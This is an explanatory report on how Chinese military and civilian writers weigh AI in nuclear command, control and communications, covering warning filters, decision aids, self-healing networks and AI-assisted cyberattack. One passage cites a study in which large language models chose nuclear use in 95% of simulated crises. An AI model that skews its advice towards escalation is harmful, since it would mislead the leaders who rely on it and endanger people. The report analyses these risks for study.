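# How Chinese strategists weigh AI in nuclear command, control and communications

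## What is nuclear command, control and communications, and how does China's system work?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. It includes the satellites and radars that detect missiles, the officers who interpret the data, the leaders who may order a launch, the procedures they follow, and the links that carry orders to missile crews, submarines and aircraft. China has been developing such a system since it tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. For most of that time, the system was modest and let a few leaders answer a nuclear attack with a small force of land-based missiles. Both the force and the system are now growing fast, and Chinese officers and scholars are debating how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect them. They expect AI to make warning faster and command better informed, but they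 also worry that it will overload leaders, shorten the time they have to decide, or give them false information during a crisis.

### From a warning to an order

Suppose an enemy fires a ballistic missile. A satellite with an infrared sensor can detect the missile's hot exhaust soon after launch and relay the data to a ground station. Software there compares the signal with what a missile should look like and tries to filter out other sources of heat or glare. Once the missile has climbed high enough, a ground radar may also detect it, and operators can use the radar track to work out roughly where the warhead will land. Duty officers then have to judge whether this is an attack, how large it is and where it came from. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom describe the US rule for this step, called dual phenomenology, which requires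 two different sources of information to confirm an incoming missile before the country retaliates. In practice the two sources are mainly infrared satellites and radars, because a fault that produces a false reading in one is unlikely to do the same in the other.

The officers pass their assessment to whoever holds authority over the weapons. If that leader decides to retaliate, an order goes out to the launch units, whose crews check that it is genuine and then act on it. If the leader decides to wait, the system has to keep the weapons where they are and continue functioning, perhaps under attack, so that a later order can get through.

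NC3 must therefore ensure that nuclear weapons fire when the legitimate authority orders it and never fire otherwise. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* defines the system in much the same way, and includes the ability to stop operations as well as start them. The two requirements conflict. Storing warheads away from missiles makes an unauthorised launch very hard, but it also makes fast retaliation hard. Letting field commanders fire on their own authority when they lose contact with the capital makes retaliation easier, but it weakens the safeguards against unauthorised launch.

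China has leaned heavily towards restraint. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) lists the country's first priority as strict control by top leaders over both putting weapons on alert and firing them, and its second as the command system's survival under attack.

### Who gives the order in China

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, has authority over China's nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping chairs it. In a report to the April 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the government described its nuclear command as "highly centralized" and the command process as "lean and efficient". It wrote that under a nuclear threat, forces raise their alert level on the commission's order.

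Official Chinese documents give little more than that. Most information about the structure comes from secondary sources, as Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. One of the fullest is a 2024 study by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. On their account, command decisions come from a Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. Below it are command posts for the military theatres and the services, which may be underground, on vehicles or in the air. In a conventional war, the missile forces would work inside a joint command with the other services. The three analysts think that in a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command.

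Cunningham describes equipment that would fit this arrangement. An automated command network lets top leaders skip levels in the chain of command, several redundant channels reach mobile land-based missiles, and China probably has technical controls that block unauthorised use. A direct line saves time and gives fewer officers a chance to delay or misuse an order, but it also makes the system depend heavily on the link between Beijing and the units.

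In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) describe six stages of a launch that analysts have reconstructed from Chinese writings. Forces begin at day-to-day readiness, then move through three classes of preparation, from Class 3 to Class 1, in which bases tighten security, get missiles ready and reach full readiness. At Class 1, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch, but they may use it only when a formal order arrives from the commission. The fifth stage is a preparatory order with exact timings and instructions. When it arrives, mobile launchers drive to their launch sites and silo crews carry out their final checks. The sixth stage is the formal order to fire.

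In peacetime the commission controls warheads physically as well as through procedures. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, in regional stores and in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains. Special units at each missile base look after the warheads and would bring them to the brigades. There may be exceptions, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had about 24 warheads mounted on missiles, and some units practise being ready to launch at short notice. But Xi has purged the leadership of the missile forces for corruption, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that a leader with such worries would hand over warheads in normal times.

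### The forces at the other end

Most of the weapons belong to the Rocket Force, the branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that operates land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional. Six of its nine numbered bases command missile brigades, one oversees the central stock of warheads, one maintains infrastructure, and one seems to handle training and tests. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 brigades, of which about 34 have nuclear-capable launchers or will soon. About 475 launchers can hold missiles that reach the continental United States.

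One of these weapons, the DF-26, is a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China has around 300 launchers for it. An opponent who sees a DF-26 crew preparing to fire may not know which kind of strike is coming, and could respond to a conventional attack as if it were a nuclear one.

China has six Type 094 submarines, each with 12 missile tubes, whose main base is on Hainan island. The Pentagon has reported "near-continuous" patrols since 2021, which Kristensen and colleagues interpret as at least one boat at sea intermittently. Some American officials have told them that the boats carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but this is unconfirmed. If they do, the commission has less physical control over these warheads than over those on land and must rely more on communications. Leaders must be able to reach a submerged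 crew when they need to, and the crew must be unable to fire without their authorization.

The air leg is the smallest. Only one brigade, at Neixiang in Henan province, is publicly known to have a nuclear mission. It flies the H-6N bomber, which carries the JL-1, a ballistic missile that China first displayed at a parade in September 2025. Kristensen and colleagues cautiously estimate that this force has 20 aircraft and up to 20 missiles.

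### No first use, and the problem of a smaller arsenal

Since 1964 China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. The government repeated this no-first-use policy in its November 2025 arms control white paper. Outsiders question whether China would keep to it in extreme cases. Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 PLA text (the Second Artillery was the Rocket Force's name until 2016), upholds no first use but also lists situations short of nuclear attack in which China might make nuclear threats, including conventional strikes on nuclear sites and major cities.

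China's no-first-use policy has critics inside the country too, who complain that it has not made China safer and would leave it in a passive position in a war over Taiwan. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general who defends the policy, calls them a minority. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reviews this debate and the evidence from exercises, which appear to assume that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons. Cheng concludes that China still follows no first use in doctrine and in operations, but that its leaders would probably consider dropping it if they faced a threat to their survival. That seems a fair reading, and it means the policy still constrains planning. A force that will fire second needs sensors, command posts and links that still work after a nuclear attack.

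It also needs weapons that survive. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, and believe its arsenal is growing faster than that of any other nuclear-armed state. Their total is uncertain because it exceeds 600 only if they assign as many as 160 warheads to new missile silos, and commercial satellite images have not shown missiles going into those silos on any large scale. The Pentagon, however, says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of them. The silos are the most visible part of the expansion. China is building 320 in three desert fields (120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin) and another 30 in the mountains for an older type of missile. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It once projected 1,500 for 2035, a forecast missing from its recent reports, but even that would be less than half the current American stockpile.

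The size of an arsenal affects how well it can withstand a surprise attack. If an attack destroyed, hypothetically, nine-tenths of an arsenal of 3,000 warheads, 300 would remain. The same attack on 620 would leave about 60, and the attacker's missile defences would have far fewer to stop. The smaller the force, the more each improvement in an opponent's accuracy, or in its ability to find hidden launchers, reduces what is left for retaliation. This vulnerability can be overstated, however. Kristensen and colleagues argue that China has launchers in tunnels across such vast mountain areas that no adversary could prevent it from retaliating with at least some missiles. It is a matter of judgement whether that is enough to deter an attack, and planners in Beijing may well want a wider margin.

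### The vocabulary of the debate

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng treat this capability as what deters nuclear powers from attacking one another, since an attacker would risk its own destruction. Counterforce attacks aim to remove it by destroying an opponent's nuclear weapons or the command system behind them. These attacks can be non-nuclear, such as a conventional missile strike on a launcher or a cyberattack that cuts the launcher off from its commanders.

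Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Not all Chinese scholars use the term this way. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, the arms control expert Li Bin describes one school that sees nuclear weapons as one factor among many in relations between states, and another that keeps to the narrow definition. The narrow definition is more useful for judging the effects of a new technology because it specifies which incentives to examine. Ding and Jiang (2025) divide stability in this narrow sense into crisis stability and arms-race stability in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on how American military AI affects stability between the two countries. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and it is weak when each side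 fears that its weapons will not survive if it waits.

Launch on warning is one answer to that fear. A state with this posture retaliates after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. This helps missiles in silos most, because they cannot move and an enemy can find them in satellite images. But leaders then have to act on sensor data alone. PLA writers use the phrase "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击), which the Pentagon equates with launch on warning. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting such a posture, while Kristensen and colleagues are less sure.

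### The growing warning network

Either way, China is building the sensors that launch on warning would require. This departs from traditional Chinese thinking, which, according to Cheng, held that a country with a second-strike capability did not need early warning because it could wait out the attack and answer afterwards. When Cunningham described the system in 2019, China relied only on radars on its own territory to warn of a nuclear attack. The Pentagon believed China had about five early-warning satellites in orbit by early 2025. Cheng names three of them, which China describes as telecommunications satellites.

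On the ground, China has large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track missiles at long range. Cheng lists sites in Xinjiang in the far west, Gansu in the north-west, Heilongjiang in the north-east, and Zhejiang and Shandong near the east coast. Wood, Stone and Corbett also describe radars that detect targets beyond the horizon and others for low-flying cruise missiles, though less is known about these outside China. They say staff at theatre command posts would collect, analyse and pass on the data.

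The Strategic Support Force, the PLA branch responsible for space and information warfare, ran the large radars until Xi dissolved it in 2024. Cheng expects the change to bring early warning more closely under the Central Military Commission, which also gives the launch order. The government now openly lists early warning among its nuclear aims, and its November 2025 white paper refers to capabilities in "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response".

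More sensors produce more data, and someone, or something, has to make sense of it within minutes.

### Three different jobs for AI

People who argue about "AI in nuclear command" often mean different systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, separates AI in the NC3 systems themselves, AI that supports decisions, and the human act of authorising a launch. Chinese writings call for a similar division based on what the machine does.

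Recognising patterns in sensor data is the most modest of these jobs. A model uses measurements from satellites and radars to estimate whether an object is a missile, a decoy or nothing of interest, and labels it accordingly, perhaps with a degree of confidence. If the label is wrong, everyone further along the chain starts with false information. Richter and Tom cite a study by researchers from PLA units at the Korla missile test site, who designed a system to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by merging data from several sensors.

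Decision-support systems go further, sorting information or proposing options for the person who decides. In a June 2025 survey of Chinese writings for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter reports that some scholars foresee AI suggesting to commanders how they might respond to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. Such a system could be right about a missile and still do harm, for example by leaving out the option of waiting or ranking it last.

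An autonomous system would choose targets or fire weapons without a person approving each decision. The extreme case is a system that retaliates automatically. A writer in the PLA's official newspaper argued against automated retaliation in 2021, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain such a system.

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from failing to distinguish these uses of AI. In November 2024 Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it still allows either country to use AI to classify warnings or draft options. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, there are many ways to bring AI into NC3 while people stay in the decision. The boundaries can also blur in use. An officer with only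 two minutes may pass on a machine's label without checking it, in which case pattern recognition has partly determined the decision.

### Who is writing

Many of the military authors work at three PLA institutions. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's leading research institute. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who publicly answered foreign doubts about no first use in 2013, directed a centre there on defence relations with the United States. The National University of Defense Technology is the most technical of the three, and its analysts have written about cyberattacks that use AI to paralyse nuclear weapons systems. The National Defense University teaches senior officers. Its press published the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that foreign specialists study for changes in doctrine. One of its scholars, Zhang Yan, has examined how conventional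 precision weapons could threaten nuclear forces. Engineers at other PLA bodies, such as the Air Force Early Warning Academy, publish narrower papers on matters like false alarms in infrared satellites. These papers seldom discuss policy, but they show which problems the engineers are trying to solve.

The civilian authors are mostly scholars of international relations, and they write more about stability and diplomacy. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, the main center is the Center for International Security and Strategy, which published Chen and Zhu's report. Its fellows include Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, so the civilian and military camps are not fully separate. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai Cuihong examines AI's effect on the great powers in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, and Jiang Tianjiao, who co-wrote the article with Ding, works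 on cyber threats to nuclear command. Jiang (2026) recalls that Chinese and American experts called for attention to those threats in unofficial talks, but that the two governments did not take up the point. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies publishes *Global Review*, the journal in which Ding and Jiang's article appeared. Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, argued in April 2025 that building AI into NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. By 2023 the literature was large enough for Su (2023) to compile an annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. Richter's survey found that Chinese experts regard AI as both an enabler and a threat in nuclear affairs, although it is uncertain how far any of them speaks for the leadership.

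## How could AI help leaders detect an attack and cope with too much information?

Chinese writers who favour AI in nuclear command would use it first in the warning network. Satellites and radars may record more data than people can read in time, so these writers want software to screen it first and pass on what matters. Some also want software to forecast an opponent's nuclear moves and draft responses for commanders. Their case is much stronger for screening warning data than for forecasting or drafting responses, mainly because missile launches are far more common than nuclear attacks.

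### From sensor data to a choice of responses

Software first has to match a satellite's heat signal with a radar's track in time and place before it can treat them as one object. It then has to screen out false signals and rockets that pose no threat. Older software did this with rules that engineers wrote by hand. A machine-learning model learns rules from labelled examples, estimates the probability that each object is a missile, and can drop those unlikely to be missiles.

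Li Qi, Qin Daguo and Wang Jun discussed target recognition in a 2020 *National Defence Technology* article, which Su excerpts in translation. They treat situational awareness, an up-to-date picture of what is where and what it is doing, as the foundation of air and space defence. Recognition is difficult because the same target can look quite different depending on its distance, its angle, the background and the amount of electronic interference. They propose simulating many kinds of battle so that a model can learn how each environment affects recognition. They were writing about missile interception, but a warning system has to solve the same problem.

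An officer needs to compare even a clean sensor track with other intelligence to understand what is going on. Han Hongtao argued in the same journal in 2022 that machine learning could cross-check intelligence data and help the military recognise a nuclear attack faster and more reliably. Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin had made much the same claim in 2020. For example, if satellite data indicate several launches, but radars detect nothing where the missiles ought to be and the enemy's communications and troop movements look normal, the system should lower its estimate of how likely an attack is. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *The Weaponization of Algorithms and the Transformation of Intelligence Decision-Making Models*, describe a similar trend across intelligence work. Algorithms let agencies draw on more varied sources, rely more on public ones, and combine different types of data.

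Predicting an opponent's actions is more ambitious. Han thinks AI may help commanders anticipate how an opponent will produce, deploy and even use nuclear weapons, and Wu and colleagues mention forecasting where an enemy might place them. Some of this is plausible, because a silo field takes years to build and satellites can photograph it repeatedly, which gives a model patterns to learn from. A decision to use nuclear weapons is harder to predict. The only wartime uses were in August 1945, against a country that had none, so a model can learn little from them about how a nuclear-armed rival would behave in a crisis.

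The last step is to propose responses. Cai, writing with Dai Liting in 2022, describes a command system that would simulate both sides' deployments and capabilities and assign a probability to every possible outcome. Wang Yuanhang, in a 2022 study of US Army command systems, discusses Deep Green, an American project modeled on the chess computer Deep Blue. The software would infer an opponent's intentions from its moves, apply preset rules of the battlefield and generate several plans. The commander would pick the best one without worrying about the details of each. Wang explains that the purpose was to automate staff officers' calculation and forecasting, and so shorten the cycle from observing to acting.

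These articles describe what AI may do, and they draw on foreign work. Wen Lihao and Long Kun, two PLA analysts, followed a 2019 article by the scholar James Johnson when they listed the uses of AI in nuclear systems. Saalman finds that Western writings inform the Chinese academic literature more generally. The Chinese articles therefore add less support than their number suggests to the Western view that AI will improve warning, and they are better evidence of what interests Chinese analysts.

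### The argument from overload

The main reason Chinese experts give for wanting AI's help is that commanders may receive too much information about an adversary's actions to make quick and informed decisions. AI could screen the incoming data, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones, which would give leaders more time to respond. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, Richter's China Brief survey for the Jamestown Foundation, summarises this argument and cites the 2021 *Journal of Intelligence* (情报杂志).

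Using AI to filter alerts is attractive because it could give officers more time to judge each one. Suppose 600 alerts reach a warning centre in ten minutes and 20 officers are on duty. Between them they have 200 minutes, or 20 seconds per alert, so they can either skim everything or examine some alerts properly and leave the rest unread. If a model discards 500 alerts, the officers have two minutes for each of the remaining 100, which should improve their judgements without requiring them to work faster.

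In a crisis, leaders further up the chain receive reports of ship movements, cyber incidents, troop alerts and foreign statements rather than radar tracks, and they must decide which of these are related. They need software that summarises and ranks the reports, which a filter that removes glare from satellite images cannot do. Checking whether a summary is correct is much harder than checking whether an object was a missile.

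The survey gives only the journal and the year, but its source is most likely a June 2021 article by Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing on how AI-based intelligence methods affect stability among the great powers. In the excerpts Su translates, Chen, Ge and Song call AI-enabled collection and processing the only way for the major nuclear powers to innovate in nuclear intelligence. But they also expect the technology to erode the stability of deterrence, and they worry that people will find it hard to step in and stop a false alarm. According to another excerpt, apparently from the same article, the results of AI-based warning are often difficult to verify in the real world. This matters for the overload argument because a filter saves work only if officers can rely on what it keeps and what it discards.

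### Would better information calm a rivalry?

Some Chinese scholars also argue that better warning would make nuclear war less likely. In the 2018 Tsinghua report that Saalman summarises, Chen and Zhu argue that nuclear-armed countries that distrust each other struggle to guess each other's intentions, and that more efficient reconnaissance can give their leaders more credible information. For example, one side might see a column of the other's missile launchers leave base. If it had only one blurred image a day, it might fear an attack. Frequent images, and software that compares the movement with earlier exercises, might show that the column is on its usual training route.

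Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning and detection would reduce misjudgement, and that AI could strengthen arms control agreements by making it more efficient to review nuclear arsenals. Chen and Zhu also think AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. Zhang sees improving the performance of warning systems, NC3 and autonomous nuclear delivery platforms as another way to reduce nuclear risk. This is hard to accept for the delivery platforms, because a rival has no obvious reason to find a better weapon reassuring.

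Chen and Zhu were writing about a more limited technology than today's. Tsinghua CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), the English listing of their report, describes AI as still "weak", meaning that it could carry out only a certain task or address a specific issue. Their claim about reconnaissance fits such software, which might count launchers or compare images, but it gives little support for using a general model to interpret a crisis and recommend a response.

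The claim is incomplete even for narrow software, because distrustful rivals need to know each other's intentions, and sensors mostly show equipment and movement. A perfect image of a DF-26 launcher would still not show an American analyst which kind of warhead it carries, or whether its crew expects to fire it. Past behaviour helps analysts interpret routine activity, but a crisis is not routine. More images may therefore do little to clarify the dangerous cases, even if they settle the harmless ones.

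Chen and Zhu raise a second objection to their own argument. Reconnaissance that reassures one country can frighten the other because it may reveal where the launchers are, and they note that China and Russia are concerned about American tracking of mobile missiles. The responses they suggest for a defender include attacking the enemy's detection devices and practising strategic deception. Either would make the enemy's information less credible, which would undo the benefit they first described. Their argument works best where both sides agree to be watched, as they would under an arms control treaty. If each side is trying to hide its forces, better sensors may only lead it to hide them more carefully.

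In a 2022 article in *Global Review*, excerpted by Su, Zhang also warns that AI's most destabilising effect on deterrence would come from machine learning that weakens countries' confidence in their second-strike forces. Both works that Saalman cites for the hopeful view are therefore by writers who also see serious dangers.

The Chinese scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on War* (2020) that AI speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting in conventional war but leaves nuclear stability unaffected. They think it cannot fundamentally change whether the major powers' nuclear weapons survive an attack and get through defences. If they are right, AI is also less valuable for early warning, because China could wait out an attack, as its traditional thinking assumed. Launch on warning is why sorting true from false signals within minutes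 is so important, and China's movement towards that posture explains the interest in automated screening more than AI itself does.

### Who checks the filter?

In the earlier example of a warning centre with 600 alerts, the model discards 500 so that the officers have time to review the other 100. This is safe only if none of the discarded alerts was a missile. If the officers check a fifth of the discards at one minute each, they use 100 of their 200 minutes and halve the time for the alerts that the model flagged. They would still have only a one-in-five chance of finding a single missile among the discards. Spot checks during an attack are therefore a poor safeguard. The officers have to know beforehand how often the model is wrong, which requires good test data.

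The amount of training data available depends on the task. States regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, and a country with infrared satellites can record the exhaust from many of these launches. Engineers can also simulate how a missile looks from different angles. A model that recognises launches can therefore learn from a reasonable set of examples, although an enemy's newest missile may be missing from it. No comparable set exists for a nuclear attack and the confusing reports that would surround it.

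Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin described this shortage in a 2022 article on military command in general, published in *Information Security and Communications Privacy*. They argue that situational awareness and decision support suffer from too little data and a lack of labels showing which judgements were correct. They also say that AI falls far short of people in telling a true picture from a false one when information is incomplete, and that the models that assess threats had not yet been tested on actual combat data. Wang Fengchun was more hopeful a year earlier, expecting intelligent command systems to draw knowledge from a few events, or even one, and predict what would follow. Models have become far more capable since both articles appeared, which weakens the comparison with people. But better models do not supply the missing record, and without it, it is difficult to tell an accurate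 forecast from one that is merely plausible.

Zhao and colleagues propose to fill the gap with data from online war games, using both civilian and military resources. The games could produce many examples of moves and countermoves. But the players would know it was a game, and the game would contain its designers' assumptions about how an American president or a Chinese leader behaves. A model could do very well on such data while having mainly learned those assumptions.

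Horowitz (2026), an American study of AI and strategic stability, gives a similar example of misplaced reliance. Relying on an algorithm to identify missile launches could have serious consequences if it was trained on too little data and is open to hacking. Horowitz adds that as the technology improves, reluctance to use it can become the mistake. A warning centre that sent every machine judgement back for a full human review would lose most of the benefit of screening.

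Merging satellite and radar data also makes warnings harder to check. The American rule of dual phenomenology works only if satellites and radars fail independently. If one model combines both feeds into a single result for the officer, a flaw in the model affects both. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) lists the possibility that an AI system becomes a single point of failure as one of three factors that could influence nuclear use. Designers can reduce this danger by showing officers the separate satellite and radar readings next to the combined result, though this again gives officers more to read.

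Leaders also need AI systems to explain their conclusions. Wu, Shi and Xia observe that people are unlikely to believe a system that issues an instruction but can't explain its choice. An officer who receives a conclusion without reasons can either trust it or go back through the underlying data. In an article that Saalman cites, Lu Chuanying, former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, argues that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems complicates decisions and adds to doubts about the system in an emergency. Unless people can quickly check the software's evidence, the work it saves the analyst may fall to the duty officer or the commander.

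### Generative AI as a source of options

The problem grows when software generates information as well as sorting it. Generative AI produces new text, images or plans in response to a request, and Chinese military writers have begun to discuss it as an aid to command. Yuan cites a 2026 article in *Military Digest* by Deng Xiaolin, Liu Mingkun and Su Junyuan on how generative AI could strengthen future warfare. According to Yuan, the technology would proactively produce information for decisions and improve situational awareness as the battlefield changes.

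In a March 2026 article in *Command Control & Simulation*, Li Teng and colleagues use the OODA loop, an American model of combat in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side gains an advantage. Yuan reports that they want AI to improve every stage through intelligent sensing, judgement, decision-making and action, and presents this as a benefit when time is short.

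Both articles are about conventional war and battlefield command in general. They do not show that the PLA plans to have generative AI write options for nuclear use, and their reasoning does not easily apply to it. In a conventional campaign, a commander can try a plan in one sector, see what happens and correct it within hours, and the software's designers can use the results to improve the next version. A leader who picks a nuclear option has no trial run and may have no chance to correct it. It is also doubtful that a faster decision loop would give China an advantage under no first use, since China can be slower than its enemy and still retaliate as long as its forces and command links survive.

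Options also take time to check. If a system offers five responses to a reported attack, and each rests on ten assumptions about which enemy forces are moving, which Chinese units can still communicate and how the other side would react, there are up to 50 assumptions to verify. Human officers make assumptions too, but a commander can question them, and unlike software, they are limited in how many plans they produce by the effort of writing each one. Wang describes the convenience of Deep Green, in which the commander selects a plan and leaves the details alone. That is dangerous when responding to a reported attack, because the details include whether a response can be reversed and how an opponent is likely to read it.

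Designers also have to consider which options the system tends to produce. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which large language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. This is a reason to test an AI military adviser for the balance of its suggestions as well as their accuracy, although a simulation with general-purpose models is a weak guide to how a purpose-built adviser would behave. If four of five options involve escalation, a leader with little time may come to see restraint as the unusual choice, even if every option is technically sound.

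Generative tools also add to the load from outside the command system. In a second article, Jia and Wang (2025) examine generative AI in cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how an opponent perceives and thinks. The tools are cheap and fast, so states and other groups can produce large amounts of material for this purpose. The material can also evolve quickly, beyond what people could write themselves, and it pollutes the information environment for a long time. The article concerns international security broadly, but the problem would also affect warning staff. During a crisis over Taiwan, they might have to deal with thousands of invented reports of troop movements and explosions on top of the real ones.

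Some sources are much more exposed to this flood than others. A rival cannot make fake launches appear to an infrared satellite by generating text, though it may have other ways to deceive the sensor. Public reports and social media are easy to fill, and they are among the open sources that Li and Ouyang see gaining importance in intelligence work. Adding them to a nuclear warning system could help an analyst understand why an opponent's forces are moving, but it could also bring in more doubtful material than the screening software removes. There is therefore a good case for keeping open sources apart from the satellite and radar data that officers use to confirm a launch.

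## Could AI make nuclear command networks harder to disable?

Chinese military authors expect AI to help command networks keep delivering orders to launch crews despite jamming, cyberattack and the loss of command posts, mainly by finding new routes for messages and catching intruders sooner. They also expect it to help attackers. AI probably helps the defender of a closed, well-maintained network more than an outsider trying to break in. But it may also make leaders less sure that their network is safe, and in a crisis that doubt could be as dangerous as real damage to the network.

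### What an order has to survive

A resilient NC3 system can still deliver a genuine order after parts of it have failed. A jammer can block a radio link with noise, an intruder can delete messages or shut down the computers that route them, and a strike can destroy a command post along with the staff who know how to work around a broken link. The system can lose many links and still function as long as at least one path to enough of the force works and crews can tell a real order from a forged one.

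Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, describes dedicated communications for the nuclear units of China's Rocket Force that combine radio, fibre-optic cables and satellites. Jamming a satellite link would not affect a buried cable. Kania thought the system might need modernising as China fielded more mobile missiles.

Submarines are harder to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals. China communicates with its Type 094 boats by very low frequency radio, which penetrates some way below the surface, and Kania counts at least two main transmitting stations. Software cannot change the fact that such stations send data slowly and need huge antennas that an enemy can easily find.

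How fast a network must recover depends on China's nuclear posture. If leaders plan to wait out an attack and retaliate later, a network that takes six hours to repair itself may be good enough. Under launch on warning, the order has to get through within minutes, so an hour-long repair would be too slow. Self-repair therefore suits China's traditional posture of delayed retaliation better than launch on warning, which it may be moving towards.

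### Networks that find another route

Han Hongtao's 2022 article on AI in nuclear combat systems, which Su excerpts, lists most of the gains that Chinese authors hope for. Han expected AI to protect nuclear command against cyberattack and jamming and to create "self-healing" networks. Han also expected autonomous systems to make communications more resilient. These were forecasts, and Han wrote that the major nuclear powers had not yet pushed explicit uses of AI in their nuclear combat systems.

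A self-healing network monitors its own links. When a relay station stops responding, software has to determine whether an enemy has destroyed, jammed or hacked it, then reroute traffic. Ordinary networks already do some of this with fixed rules. A machine-learning model could also detect that a link is deteriorating before it fails, or choose the route that an enemy is least likely to jam next. If a computer has been hacked, the software could disconnect it, restore it from a clean copy and reconnect it.

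The software could also misclassify a surge of crisis messages as an intrusion and cut off an uncompromised missile brigade. An attacker who understood how the software worked could try to provoke that error. Designers could require an officer's approval before the software cuts a unit's last link. Extra communication routes also give an enemy more places to insert a forged message, so crews need to authenticate the order itself, whichever route it arrives by.

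AI could help radios resist jamming in a similar way. Radios have long avoided jammers by hopping between frequencies. A model that monitors a wide band could learn a jammer's patterns, switch the radio to frequencies that aren't jammed and adjust the antenna to reduce interference. This helps against a jammer with limited power, but much less against one strong enough to cover every available frequency. The PLA analysts Wen Lihao and Long Kun also list better resistance to jamming and false signals among AI's benefits, but they are describing the systems that deliver warheads, not command networks.

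An autonomous relay could replace a lost link. The US Navy's TACAMO aircraft pass orders to submarines, and Kania suggested that the PLA might develop something similar from its airborne early-warning planes. An uncrewed version could use AI to hold its position, avoid threats and connect to nearby nodes without an operator, whose control link might be jammed. In the 2020 article on air and space defence that Su excerpts, Li Qi, Qin Daguo and Wang Jun imagine orbiting anti-missile weapons that link up with other spacecraft and form a network on their own. Communications relays could form networks in the same way.

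Such relays could be numerous if, as Jia and Wang argue, AI makes uncrewed units cheaper. They also argue that AI lets conventional forces fight in decentralised networks, which are more flexible and survive better. With 50 cheap relays, a commander can lose ten and still have a connection. The Central Military Commission could use such a network for China's nuclear forces and still keep tight control of every launch, provided that the relays can only pass on orders and never issue them.

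### Looking for flaws and intruders

AI could also stop some attacks before they do any damage. According to China Brief, Chinese experts expect it to look for weaknesses and breaches without human direction and to identify "advanced persistent threats", skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. A model can check a system's code for mistakes, or feed a copy of the system thousands of odd inputs to see which ones break it. To find intruders, it learns the network's normal traffic and flags departures, such as a maintenance account that starts copying files at night.

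In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense*, Jia Yan, Fang Binxing and colleagues (2021) expect AI to greatly improve cyber defence in general because it can handle huge amounts of varied data in real time. Wang Sai, Li Da and colleagues (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Technology Center in Beijing, examined how AI could detect attacks on the networks that support the physical protection of nuclear facilities. Protecting launch orders is a different task, but both involve closed networks where a breach could be disastrous.

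An intrusion detector should spot intruders more easily on a closed network, where peacetime traffic is probably sparse and regular. In a crisis, however, everyone sends more messages, units move and backup links come on. The detector may then raise the most false alarms when officers have the least time to deal with them.

### The same tools in an attacker's hands

Luo Xi, whom Su also translates, described future nuclear command in 2019 as a "new trinity" of AI, cyber and nuclear systems. Luo agreed that autonomous systems could help command networks resist and recover from attacks. But an attacker could also combine autonomous systems with cyber weapons to strike warheads, delivery vehicles or command systems. The software could hide its own weaknesses while searching for the opponent's, which would give the more advanced country a large advantage in the first round.

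AI-assisted cyberattacks worry China because it expects its main rival to be ahead in AI. China Brief reports that Chinese analysts believe AI could make it easier to find "zero-day" flaws, which a system's maker does not yet know about, and could produce malicious software that rewrites itself to avoid detection. Some point to the Bush and Obama administrations' efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme by cyberattack as a sign of what China might face. The comparison is loose, since slowing a weapons programme is a different task from cutting off an established force from its commanders, but those efforts do show that Washington has considered nuclear systems a legitimate target.

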